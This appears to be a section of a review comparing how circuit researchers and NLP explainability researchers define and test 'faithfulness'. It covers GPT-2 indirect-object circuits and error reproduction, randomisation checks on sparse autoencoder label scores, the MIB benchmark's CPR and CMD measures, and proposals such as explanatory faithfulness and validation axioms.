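Most criticism of circuit scores so far has come from circuit researchers. NLP researchers who follow Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines would object to some of the same work on other grounds, and circuit researchers would object to much of what NLP and explainable AI papers call faithful. Some of these objections show that a claim is false, while others show only that readers from another field are likely to misunderstand it.

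### Gold labels

The logit difference for the sentence about Mary and John depends on the right answer, because researchers always subtract the wrong name's logit from the right one's. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using gold labels to test faithfulness, partly because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an average logit difference of 3.55 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The paper's own circuit reaches 3.62 and an earlier circuit reaches 4.11, which are 101% and 108% on its normalised scale. If a higher score is assumed to be better, the earlier circuit wins, even though its logit difference is further from the model's.

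Circuit researchers can reply that they compare the circuit with the model, not with the truth. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, so a circuit loses faithfulness if it does the task better than the model. On a single prompt, this gap doesn't depend on which answer is labeled correct. If researchers subtracted the logit for "Mary" from the logit for "John" instead of the reverse, both logit differences would change sign and the gap would stay the same size.

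The label "faithful" starts to matter when researchers average over many prompts. Suppose a model gets 990 prompts right, with a logit difference of 4 on each, and 10 prompts wrong, with a logit difference of −1. Its average is 3.95. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.95 on all 1,000 prompts matches that average, even though it gives the right answer on the 10 prompts the model gets wrong.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether real circuits have this fault. The researchers cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the requirement that an explanation should cover a model's errors, so they are applying the NLP rule to their own field, circuit research. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 test prompts. They ran each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right, and recorded how often the circuit chose the same name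 as the model. The table gives the results when averages replace the activations outside the circuit.

| Circuit | Circuit score | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Hanna and colleagues' method, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
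| Edge Pruning (another automated search), 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The 26-head circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Only two names are possible, so the circuit is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer from the model. It is slightly better at the task than the model it is meant to explain.

Circuit researchers can also reply that KL divergence compares the whole output distribution and needs no label. But removing the label from the measure is evidently not enough, because the three automated methods in the table all used KL divergence to find their circuits and still missed most of the errors.

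One reason is that KL divergence is also an average over prompts, and errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used in the search. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight. The circuits then reproduced 37.0% of errors instead of 9.3%, but their agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation. When Gemma 2 2B answered multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of the examples used in the search were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

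Another possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. In this comparison, one Llama 3.1 circuit for the science questions no longer did worse on errors, reproducing 54.9% of them and 46.7% of the narrow correct answers. The comparison made little difference for indirect objects, where the 26 heads still reproduced 94.9% of the narrow correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. The results also vary by task, and one circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

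Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit had left out. They made 63 additions, restoring attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, on which the model had made 225 errors. The larger circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

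Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced the information these heads took from a word like "bone" with what they would have taken from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. Holding the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed prevented the switch on 68 of those 107 prompts. So the object seems to affect which name GPT-2 small outputs, partly through heads that Wang and colleagues had already found. The procedure they described (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) does not involve the object.

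This case study covers one circuit, and Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object word matters. They regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and their controls show why. In another experiment, they reproduced more errors by changing the replacement activations, but adding a constant to the logit for the wrong name did at least as well.

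The reply to the gold-label objection is therefore partly right. A circuit score does measure closeness to the model, and nobody who reports one is claiming that the model is correct. But the usual averages show very little about the model's mistakes, which Jacovi and Goldberg meant their rule to cover. The 26 heads preserve GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name, but they don't explain its choice on most of the prompts where it chooses the wrong one.

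### Labels that read well

Researchers often present an autoencoder feature with a short label and some texts that fit it. If they call the feature faithful on that evidence, Jacovi and Goldberg would say they have measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, similarly complained that research on saliency maps and single neurons relied too much on intuition, and they asked for hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

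Today a language model usually writes the labels by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describing what they have in common. To score a label, researchers give it to a language model along with some new examples, and the model guesses which of them activate the feature. This is better than asking whether a label sounds right, because a label can sound right and still predict badly. It also means that the rule against human judgement doesn't quite apply. But the score only measures how well the label matches the feature. Researchers need other evidence to show that the feature reflects something the model being studied has learned.

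Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores supply that evidence. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every parameter with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. A third used Pythia's saved parameters from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random embedding each time a token appeared, so that no feature could respond consistently to a particular word.

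They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models.

A feature's label can mean very little, as one example from a fully randomised model shows. The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the three texts that activated it most strongly, it was active only on the token "Stark", which appeared in mentions of Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark.

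Heap and colleagues cite the randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps, and their experiment applies the same idea to autoencoders. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps themselves and found that some hardly changed when the model was randomised. Heap and colleagues instead trained a new autoencoder on each randomised model and compared the scores, so the features may be completely different even where the scores are the same. Their result therefore weakens the score as evidence of learned features, but it does not show that autoencoders ignore the model.

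*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a preprint that was later retitled, measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In randomised models, the activity was mostly concentrated on one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, and some were active on many different tokens while still fitting their labels well. A feature for a single token might even accurately describe a random network, which passes on some of the structure of its input. The preprint's newer title fits these results better than the original.

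Critics compared the finding to a well-known 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. This happened because the usual analysis ran many tests without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of the same kind of result. A probe trained on a version of BERT with random weights did better than chance at predicting whether film-review sentences were positive.

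One commenter in a forum discussion called *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* was less impressed, pointing out that single-token features are the easiest kind to label and probably account for the similar scores. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's first autoencoder paper, from 2023, which reported a test on a one-layer model with random weights. The Anthropic researchers found many single-token features, such as one for "span", and other features they couldn't make sense of. So mechanistic researchers were running a randomisation check on autoencoders well before Heap and colleagues published theirs. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that automated label scores also differed between the random and trained one-layer models in the 2023 paper. Their own results suggest that the scores distinguish random from trained models less well as models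 get larger.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the autoencoder but not the language model. In one version, each feature's output direction had to stay close to a random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On Gemma 2 2B, the labels for these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The restricted autoencoder also did about as well in an editing test, in which researchers alter the features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, and check that the model still says people there speak French.

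These directions are only partly random, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each one to add a learned part three-quarters as long as its random part. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. That is still high enough to cast doubt on the view that an intervention settles whether features are real. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders.

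Researchers have since used such checks to choose between measures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for an image model with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores on measures that match features to annotated concepts dropped sharply without training, but scores on one existing measure hardly changed, and on another the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used other tests on the measures in SAEBench and recommends abandoning two. Some methods for finding features pass a randomisation check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tried its method on untrained versions of three language models. In two of them, none of 175 candidate features reached the method's threshold, and in the third 11 did.

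Annotated concepts are human labels, so they raise the earlier problem. A measure that uses them can show that an autoencoder has found concepts people recognise, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules it can't show that the model uses those concepts, even if it separates trained autoencoders from random ones well.

### Reading a mechanism from the weights

Jacovi and Goldberg also tell researchers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. This applies to mechanistic researchers even when they read a mechanism directly from a model's weights. They can multiply two weight vectors to calculate exactly how strongly one component drives another, but the calculation doesn't show what each component represents or whether the connection matters when the rest of the model is active.

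*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this for transformers in which most weights are zero, a design meant to make them easier to interpret. It uses ablation to measure each weight's effect and counts a weight as robustly interpretable only if the interpretation holds up on new data. In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with about 1% in an ordinary model. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the model's predictions passed. The design helps, but most of the non-zero weights still failed, so sparsity alone doesn't show that a weight is interpretable.

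*Sparse Transformer* also describes a model built for interpretability, and tests it with label scores. GPT-4o mini described 100 neurons and then used each description to classify new texts. Its accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers also examined 20 neurons by hand. Because the neurons are part of the model itself, the researchers don't have to show that they match another network, as they would with an autoencoder or transcoder. The scores support the claim that people can understand when the neurons are active. They can't support a claim about mechanism, because they don't measure how later layers use the neurons.

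Researchers who use a sparse replacement also have to show that it works like the part it replaces. Dunefsky and colleagues' calculations from transcoder weights can't show this, but Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model against the original. Mechanistic researchers generally test claims of inherent interpretability, although some of their tests measure only readability or whether outputs match.

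NLP researchers have not always followed this rule either. Before Jacovi and Goldberg published it, DeYoung and colleagues had exempted models that classify a text from an extracted passage, because they considered such models faithful by design.

### What a circuit researcher would reject

Circuit researchers can object in turn that most attributions and rationales are based on inputs and outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such explanations *underspecified*, because many explanations fit the same behaviour.

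Suppose NLP researchers claim that a classifier called a review negative because of "tedious" and "left early". Their evidence is that its confidence drops sharply when those words are removed and stays high when only they are kept. A classifier could pass both tests by looking up each phrase in a list of complaints or by inferring that the reviewer walked out before the end. A circuit researcher would say that the rationale identifies which words the classifier depended on, but not how it reached its answer.

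The same goes for LIME and SHAP, which never look inside the model. Gradients are a less obvious case, because researchers calculate them from the model's weights. But like the Jacobians that Olah wanted to match, gradients can agree even when two networks take different steps, so a plain gradient map only describes how the output responds to the input. Grad-CAM does use the activations of one layer, but a circuit researcher would still want to know what the rest of the network does with them.

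Other communities would be most likely to reject faithfulness claims based on fidelity scores. If a decision tree agrees with a bank's network on 95% of applicants, the bank can use the tree to predict the network's decisions. But the bank would have no evidence about the network's mechanism, so it couldn't justify telling a refused applicant that the network applied the tree's rules.

NLP researchers can reasonably defend rationales by replying that erasing a word is also an intervention and supports a causal claim about the input, which is often the claim people care about. Someone who was refused a loan, for example, may want to know whether her postcode counted against her. She can't learn this from a list of attention heads, but if changing the postcode changes the decision, she knows that it did.

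They can also point out that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies that found apparent circuits and causal explanations in random networks. It attributes much of the trouble with causal methods to *overdetermination*, where several pathways in a network are each enough to produce the behaviour.

### Tests that both traditions use

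Despite these disagreements, NLP and circuit researchers use nearly the same two tests. They pick out the part that is supposed to matter, then see what happens when they keep only that part and when they remove it. In the table, m(x)ⱼ is the probability of the model's predicted answer j for text x, r is the rationale, and F is the average logit difference for the model M or the circuit C.

| Test | Rationale | Circuit |
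|---|---|---|
| Keep only the chosen part | Sufficiency: m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ | F(M) − F(C) |
| Remove the chosen part | Comprehensiveness: m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ | F(M) − F(M∖C) |

A good explanation should give a small difference in the first row and a large one in the second.

The two versions also fail in the same way. Erasing "tedious" from a review barely affects the classifier while "left early" remains, just as ablating the Name Mover Heads barely affects GPT-2 small while their backups remain. In both cases, a researcher who relied on removal alone would wrongly conclude that the removed part was unimportant. Both traditions compare their selections with random ones. DeYoung and colleagues used random words. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* uses 100 random circuits, each with as many heads as its own circuit. The random circuits had an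 average logit difference of −1.97.

The NLP version is better designed in one respect. DeYoung and colleagues measure the probability of the model's predicted answer, correct or not, so their formulas need no gold label. Circuit researchers could do the same by subtracting the logit of the model's second choice from that of its first. An average would still hide rare errors, but a circuit would no longer score higher by correcting them.

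Researchers can conclude more from the circuit version. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test which words the output depends on, while the circuit tests show which components can produce the output and which it needs. Neither pair of tests identifies the steps that lead from the words to the output.

### The claims compared

The last column of the table separates claims that are false or unsupported by the evidence from claims that are true in one sense but easy to misread in another.

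| Claim | Objecting rule | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The circuit is faithful because it keeps 96% of the logit difference" | Tests should not use gold labels (NLP) | The standard is the model's own average | True of average performance. Misread if taken to cover the model's errors |
| "The search used KL divergence, so the circuit accounts for the model's mistakes" | An explanation must cover mistakes (NLP) | KL divergence needs no label | False for the indirect-object circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested |
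| "The feature is faithful because its label reads well" | Human judgement measures plausibility (NLP) | The label also predicts when the feature is active | Does not follow. The label may be true of the feature without the feature being true of the model |
| "High label scores show that the autoencoder found what the model learned" | The result should change when the model is random (explainable AI) | Features from trained models are more complex | Does not follow from the scores. Closer study of the features may support it |
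| "The transcoder's weights show the mechanism" | Inherent interpretability needs a test (NLP) | The calculation is exact, and some researchers do test the replacement | True of the transcoder. Misread if taken to describe the original layer without further tests |
| "The model based its answer on these words" | Nobody examined the inside of the model (circuit research) | Erasing words is an intervention on the input | True if it means that the output depends on the words. Misread if taken as an account of the steps |
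| "The network applies the tree's rules because they agree on 95% of cases" | Matching outputs do not identify a mechanism (circuit research) | The tree is useful for prediction | Does not follow, even at 100% agreement |

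## Proposals to split, strengthen or replace the term

Several claims in the table above are true in one sense of "faithful" and misleading in another. Researchers who want to prevent this disagree about the cause. Some say the term covers two measures. Others blame weak tests, a loose definition, or conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

### Splitting the score

According to *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), circuit researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task. Others want every component that affects the model's performance, including those that reduce it, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Some studies look for the second kind of circuit but score it as if it were the first. Hanna and Belinkov co-wrote *MIB*, and their own circuit research is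 among the work it discusses.

Mueller and colleagues keep the normalised circuit score, on which the fully ablated model gets 0 and the full model gets 1. They want to compare search methods rather than single circuits, so they use each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the score of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, the two new measures are

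CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average score across circuit sizes, where higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from the full model's score of 1, where 0 is best. Suppose one method's circuits score 1.3 at every size below the full model, perhaps because they leave out the Negative Name Mover Heads, and another's score 0.9. The first method has a better CPR (1.3 versus 0.9) but a worse CMD (0.3 versus 0.1).

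The measures also rank real methods differently. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. A method that ranks individual neurons had the best CPR, 1.87, but its CMD was 0.33. Edge attribution patching had the best CMD, 0.09, with a CPR of 1.00. Each method's two scores come from differently built circuits, because Mueller and colleagues used the most helpful components to measure CPR and the most influential ones, helpful or harmful, to measure CMD.

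Both formulas give most of the weight to large circuits. Half of each integral comes from circuits with more than half of the model's connections. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections, the only ones a person could hope to understand, contribute about 1%. This probably explains why random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 instead of 0. They do very little until they contain most of the model, but the last circuit in the series is the full model.

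Neither measure requires mechanism agreement. Unlike CPR, CMD penalises a circuit for outperforming the model, but it compares averages, which can hide the model's mistakes. Mueller and colleagues also tried the methods on a model they had trained to identify indirect objects using a known circuit. Patching each connection separately gave the best CPR and CMD for GPT-2 small on that task, but on the model with the known circuit it ranked the true connections worse than a random ranking did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect), possibly because they ran this slow method on fewer examples.

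The other half of the benchmark does test claims about steps. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and says which activations hold the carry. The test runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, but replaces those activations with their values from 30 + 47, which has none. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With the best choice of activations, the proposal correctly predicted Llama 3.1's output in 65% of such tests. This measure is much more informative about mechanism than CPR or CMD, although Mueller and colleagues left out inputs that the model answers wrongly. They also call it faithfulness, which gives the word a third meaning in the benchmark, alongside CPR and CMD.

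### Adding more tests

Because Miller and colleagues found that scores depend on the ablation, other researchers have stopped relying on a single score. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that evaluates a circuit in six ways.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | The circuit score when activations from corrupted inputs replace everything outside the circuit |
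| Ablation | The circuit score when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit |
| Stability | The overlap between circuits that a method finds from different samples of the same task |
| Robustness | Whether the circuit still performs well on paraphrased prompts, prompts with a distracting sentence, or prompts with other names or words |
| Baseline comparison | Whether the circuit does better than circuits of equal size that consist of random components or of those with the largest weights |
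| Generalisation | The circuit's performance on a related task, divided by its performance on the original one |

An optional seventh test repeats the search several times and checks whether editing the model with the resulting circuits has consistent effects.

These tests would expose many bad circuits, such as one that works only with averages or only for one sample of prompts. But some of the tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. A search method that always returned the same irrelevant heads would be perfectly stable, and a circuit that scored 0.2 on both tasks would have a generalisation ratio of 1. None of the six tests requires mechanism agreement, because five compare performance and the stability test compares lists of components and their scores. A circuit could therefore pass all six before anyone had explained what its parts do.

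*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes five dimensions of evaluation: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. It defines attribution faithfulness narrowly, as whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. Suppose a method gives an attention head scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three prompts, and ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 1, 2 and 3. The scores correlate perfectly with the effects but are too low by 1.8 on average. The review includes measures of both the correlation and the average error.

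Causal validity covers whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether they affect that behaviour more than others. The new categories do not remove the old confusion. One version of the circuit score appears under attribution faithfulness, and a similar one, called sufficiency, appears under causal validity. The review's measures of completeness include the share of prompts on which intervening on the components has a noticeable effect, whereas Wang and colleagues had used "completeness" for whether a circuit and the model still match after the same parts are removed from both.

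The review comes closer than CircuitKIT to requiring mechanism agreement, because it recommends swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changes accordingly. These swaps can test an account of what the components represent, as in the example of the carry, but researchers can calculate all the review's scores for a circuit without such an account. The review also concedes that its measures are not uniquely correct, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies.

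### Requiring the steps to match

If faithfulness is defined only in terms of outputs, adding performance tests will not make it a measure of mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi) proposes a different definition, *explanatory faithfulness*, which, like Olah's mechanistic faithfulness, depends on how the model gets its answers.

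Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin from the fact that neural networks can handle data they were not trained on. A network can do this because it has learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make data compressible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. They argue that the computation a network has learned is therefore already an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Their formal definition requires the explanation to give intermediate activations that closely match the model's own at each layer.

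Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that without ur-explanations this definition is impossible, and that calling a circuit equivalent to a model could only be a claim about behavioural statistics. The implication that anyone who rejects ur-explanations has to settle for output agreement seems too strong. A model has intermediate activations whether or not they amount to an explanation, and the formal definition compares only activations. Somebody who thinks a network has many equally good levels of description could still test an explanation layer by layer and reject it if the layers don't match. They would just have no grounds for calling a successful explanation the only correct one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but even if they are right, researchers may be unable to tell which explanation it is. In Méloux and colleagues' small network, for example, two different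 algorithms passed the same intervention test.

The definition is also hard to apply to ordinary explanations. An explanation such as "the model discards the repeated name" doesn't list activations, so somebody has to decide which ones it predicts.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ask researchers to state that decision explicitly. They treat the network and the explanation as two programs and divide them into the same number of steps. The researcher supplies functions that translate the network's activations into the explanation's terms and back again. The explanation has to give the same outputs as the network on most inputs, and it also has to satisfy four axioms:

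- After every step, the network's translated activations match the explanation's own intermediate result.
- Each step of the explanation, if it starts from the network's translated activations, gives the right next result.
- The output stays the same if the explanation carries out the first few steps and the network finishes.
- The output stays the same if the explanation replaces any single step of the network.

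Each axiom must hold for at least 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is a small error rate. Researchers can estimate the error rate by counting failures on a test set, without human-labelled answers. They have to check sequences of steps as well as single steps because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on a different 1% of inputs, the whole explanation may fail on 10%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses like "x₀ or not x₂" and at most five variables. They concluded that the model first reads the clauses and then tries combinations of true and false, which is practical because five variables allow only 32. They report evidence that this account satisfies all four axioms. They also note that causal scrubbing and related methods compare outputs after an intervention but tend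 not to check directly whether the intermediate results match.

A false explanation can satisfy the axioms if the translation is too powerful. Take a merge-sort program that sorts four numbers by sorting each pair and then merging the pairs. Suppose someone claims that it does a complete insertion sort in the first step and nothing in the second. If the translation function is allowed to sort, it turns the program's sorted pairs into a fully sorted list, as the false explanation predicts. The replacement tests succeed too, because merging the two halves of a sorted list leaves it sorted. All four axioms hold, but only because the translation does part of the sorting. Palumbo and colleagues accept that their axioms may not be sufficient and leave two more informal ones for future work. The sorting example suggests researchers should also limit how much the translation can compute.

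### Matching claims to evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* mainly addresses what researchers conclude from their tests. It sorts claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of causal questions. The first level, association, covers whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, covers whether, for one particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level.

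Saying that GPT-2 small predicted "Mary" in the sentence about the store because of Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit is a counterfactual claim. It implies that the prediction in that sentence would have been different without those heads. The circuit score is interventional evidence, which researchers get by ablating the rest of the model and averaging the results over many prompts. It supports the weaker claim that, under this ablation, the 26 heads are enough to preserve most of the model's average preference for the right name. To call the circuit *the* mechanism, researchers must also rule out other circuits, which the paper treats as a separate requirement.

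Counterfactual claims may be easier to test in neural networks than in medicine, where a doctor can't see how the same patient would have done without a drug. A researcher can rerun GPT-2 small on the same sentence with the 26 heads ablated. But the result depends on what replaces the heads' activations and what stays fixed. According to the paper, researchers need a causal model of the network to specify what stays fixed.

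The paper's pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. The estimate is rough because the classification relied on common verbs, and a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" a concept may be following a convention rather than making a causal claim. The paper attributes the result to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

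For the same kind of evidence, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes confidence intervals that stay valid however long the testing continues. Interpretability researchers often look at results as they come in, change the test set and search for counterexamples, which may make ordinary confidence intervals wrong. The proposed intervals make a score more trustworthy without changing what it measures.

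### Leaving the word alone

Researchers could also keep "faithfulness" and define it in each paper. Different fields often use the same word, and logicians have no reason to give up "faithful interpretation" just because AI researchers talk about faithful explanations. Hanna and colleagues defined their own sense of the word precisely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes most earlier definitions as informal and gives a precise one for attributions. It calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a specified set of interventions within a specified tolerance, and if those interventions are valid. If the interventions mask words, for example, the model must have seen masked text during training. This rule avoids the unfamiliar inputs that made erasure tests hard to interpret. Because the definition is explicit, readers can see that it does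 not require mechanism agreement.

Another argument for leaving the word alone is that a method's usefulness may matter more than whether it describes the model's mechanism correctly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that bring them closer to an ultimate goal and judge methods by success at those tasks. If a transcoder feature reliably helps a company detect requests for malware, the company may not care whether the original layer uses that feature.

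The paper replies that success on a test task is good evidence about the real goal only if whatever made the method succeed also holds outside the test. It cites probes based on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. The company in the example would still want to know why the feature works, since people who ask for malware may start to word their requests differently. But the company might not need a full account of the mechanism if it tested the feature on enough kinds of request.

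In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, argue that researchers have developed methods before agreeing on what explanations are for or how to evaluate them, which makes results hard to compare or build on. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any objective for explanations. At least 45% therefore claimed to test faithfulness without such a definition. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the answers and agreed with 88% of them.

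They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 23.5% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

These results suggest that many papers don't state a definition, which is a problem for the view that stating one is enough. The results don't show that everyone needs the same definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that foundations could emerge from work on methods, as happened in deep learning. They reply that deep-learning researchers could at least see their models' predictions improving, while explainability researchers have no clear sign of progress.

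They aim their criticism mainly at methods meant to help users, not at research that studies model internals for scientific understanding, so it may not apply to much of circuit research. Their own account of faithfulness also leaves the main dispute open, because they want an explanation to be consistent with "the underlying model or with the specific behavioral property it targets", which would allow either mechanism agreement or output agreement.

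### Which proposals have caught on

Other researchers have adopted Mueller and colleagues' two scores. The BlackboxNLP workshop used them in a 2025 competition for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both scores, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD when it compares methods on the benchmark.

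*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses both scores but objects to CMD, because a method that correctly identifies components that harm performance will include them in its circuits and get a worse CMD for the lower performance. The objection is reasonable for small circuits, which may contain a harmful component without the helpful ones that outweigh it in the full model. But using CPR alone would again reward circuits for doing the task better than the model.

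There is less sign that other researchers have adopted the stricter definitions, though *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses the term "explanatory faithfulness". CircuitKIT and the five-part framework in *Understanding AI from the Inside* are both from 2026, so it is too early to judge their influence. Both use Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it under causal validity instead of attribution faithfulness.

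Researchers who use CPR and CMD still use the older term "faithfulness". The report on the BlackboxNLP competition, like the benchmark, defines CPR as the area under the "faithfulness curve".
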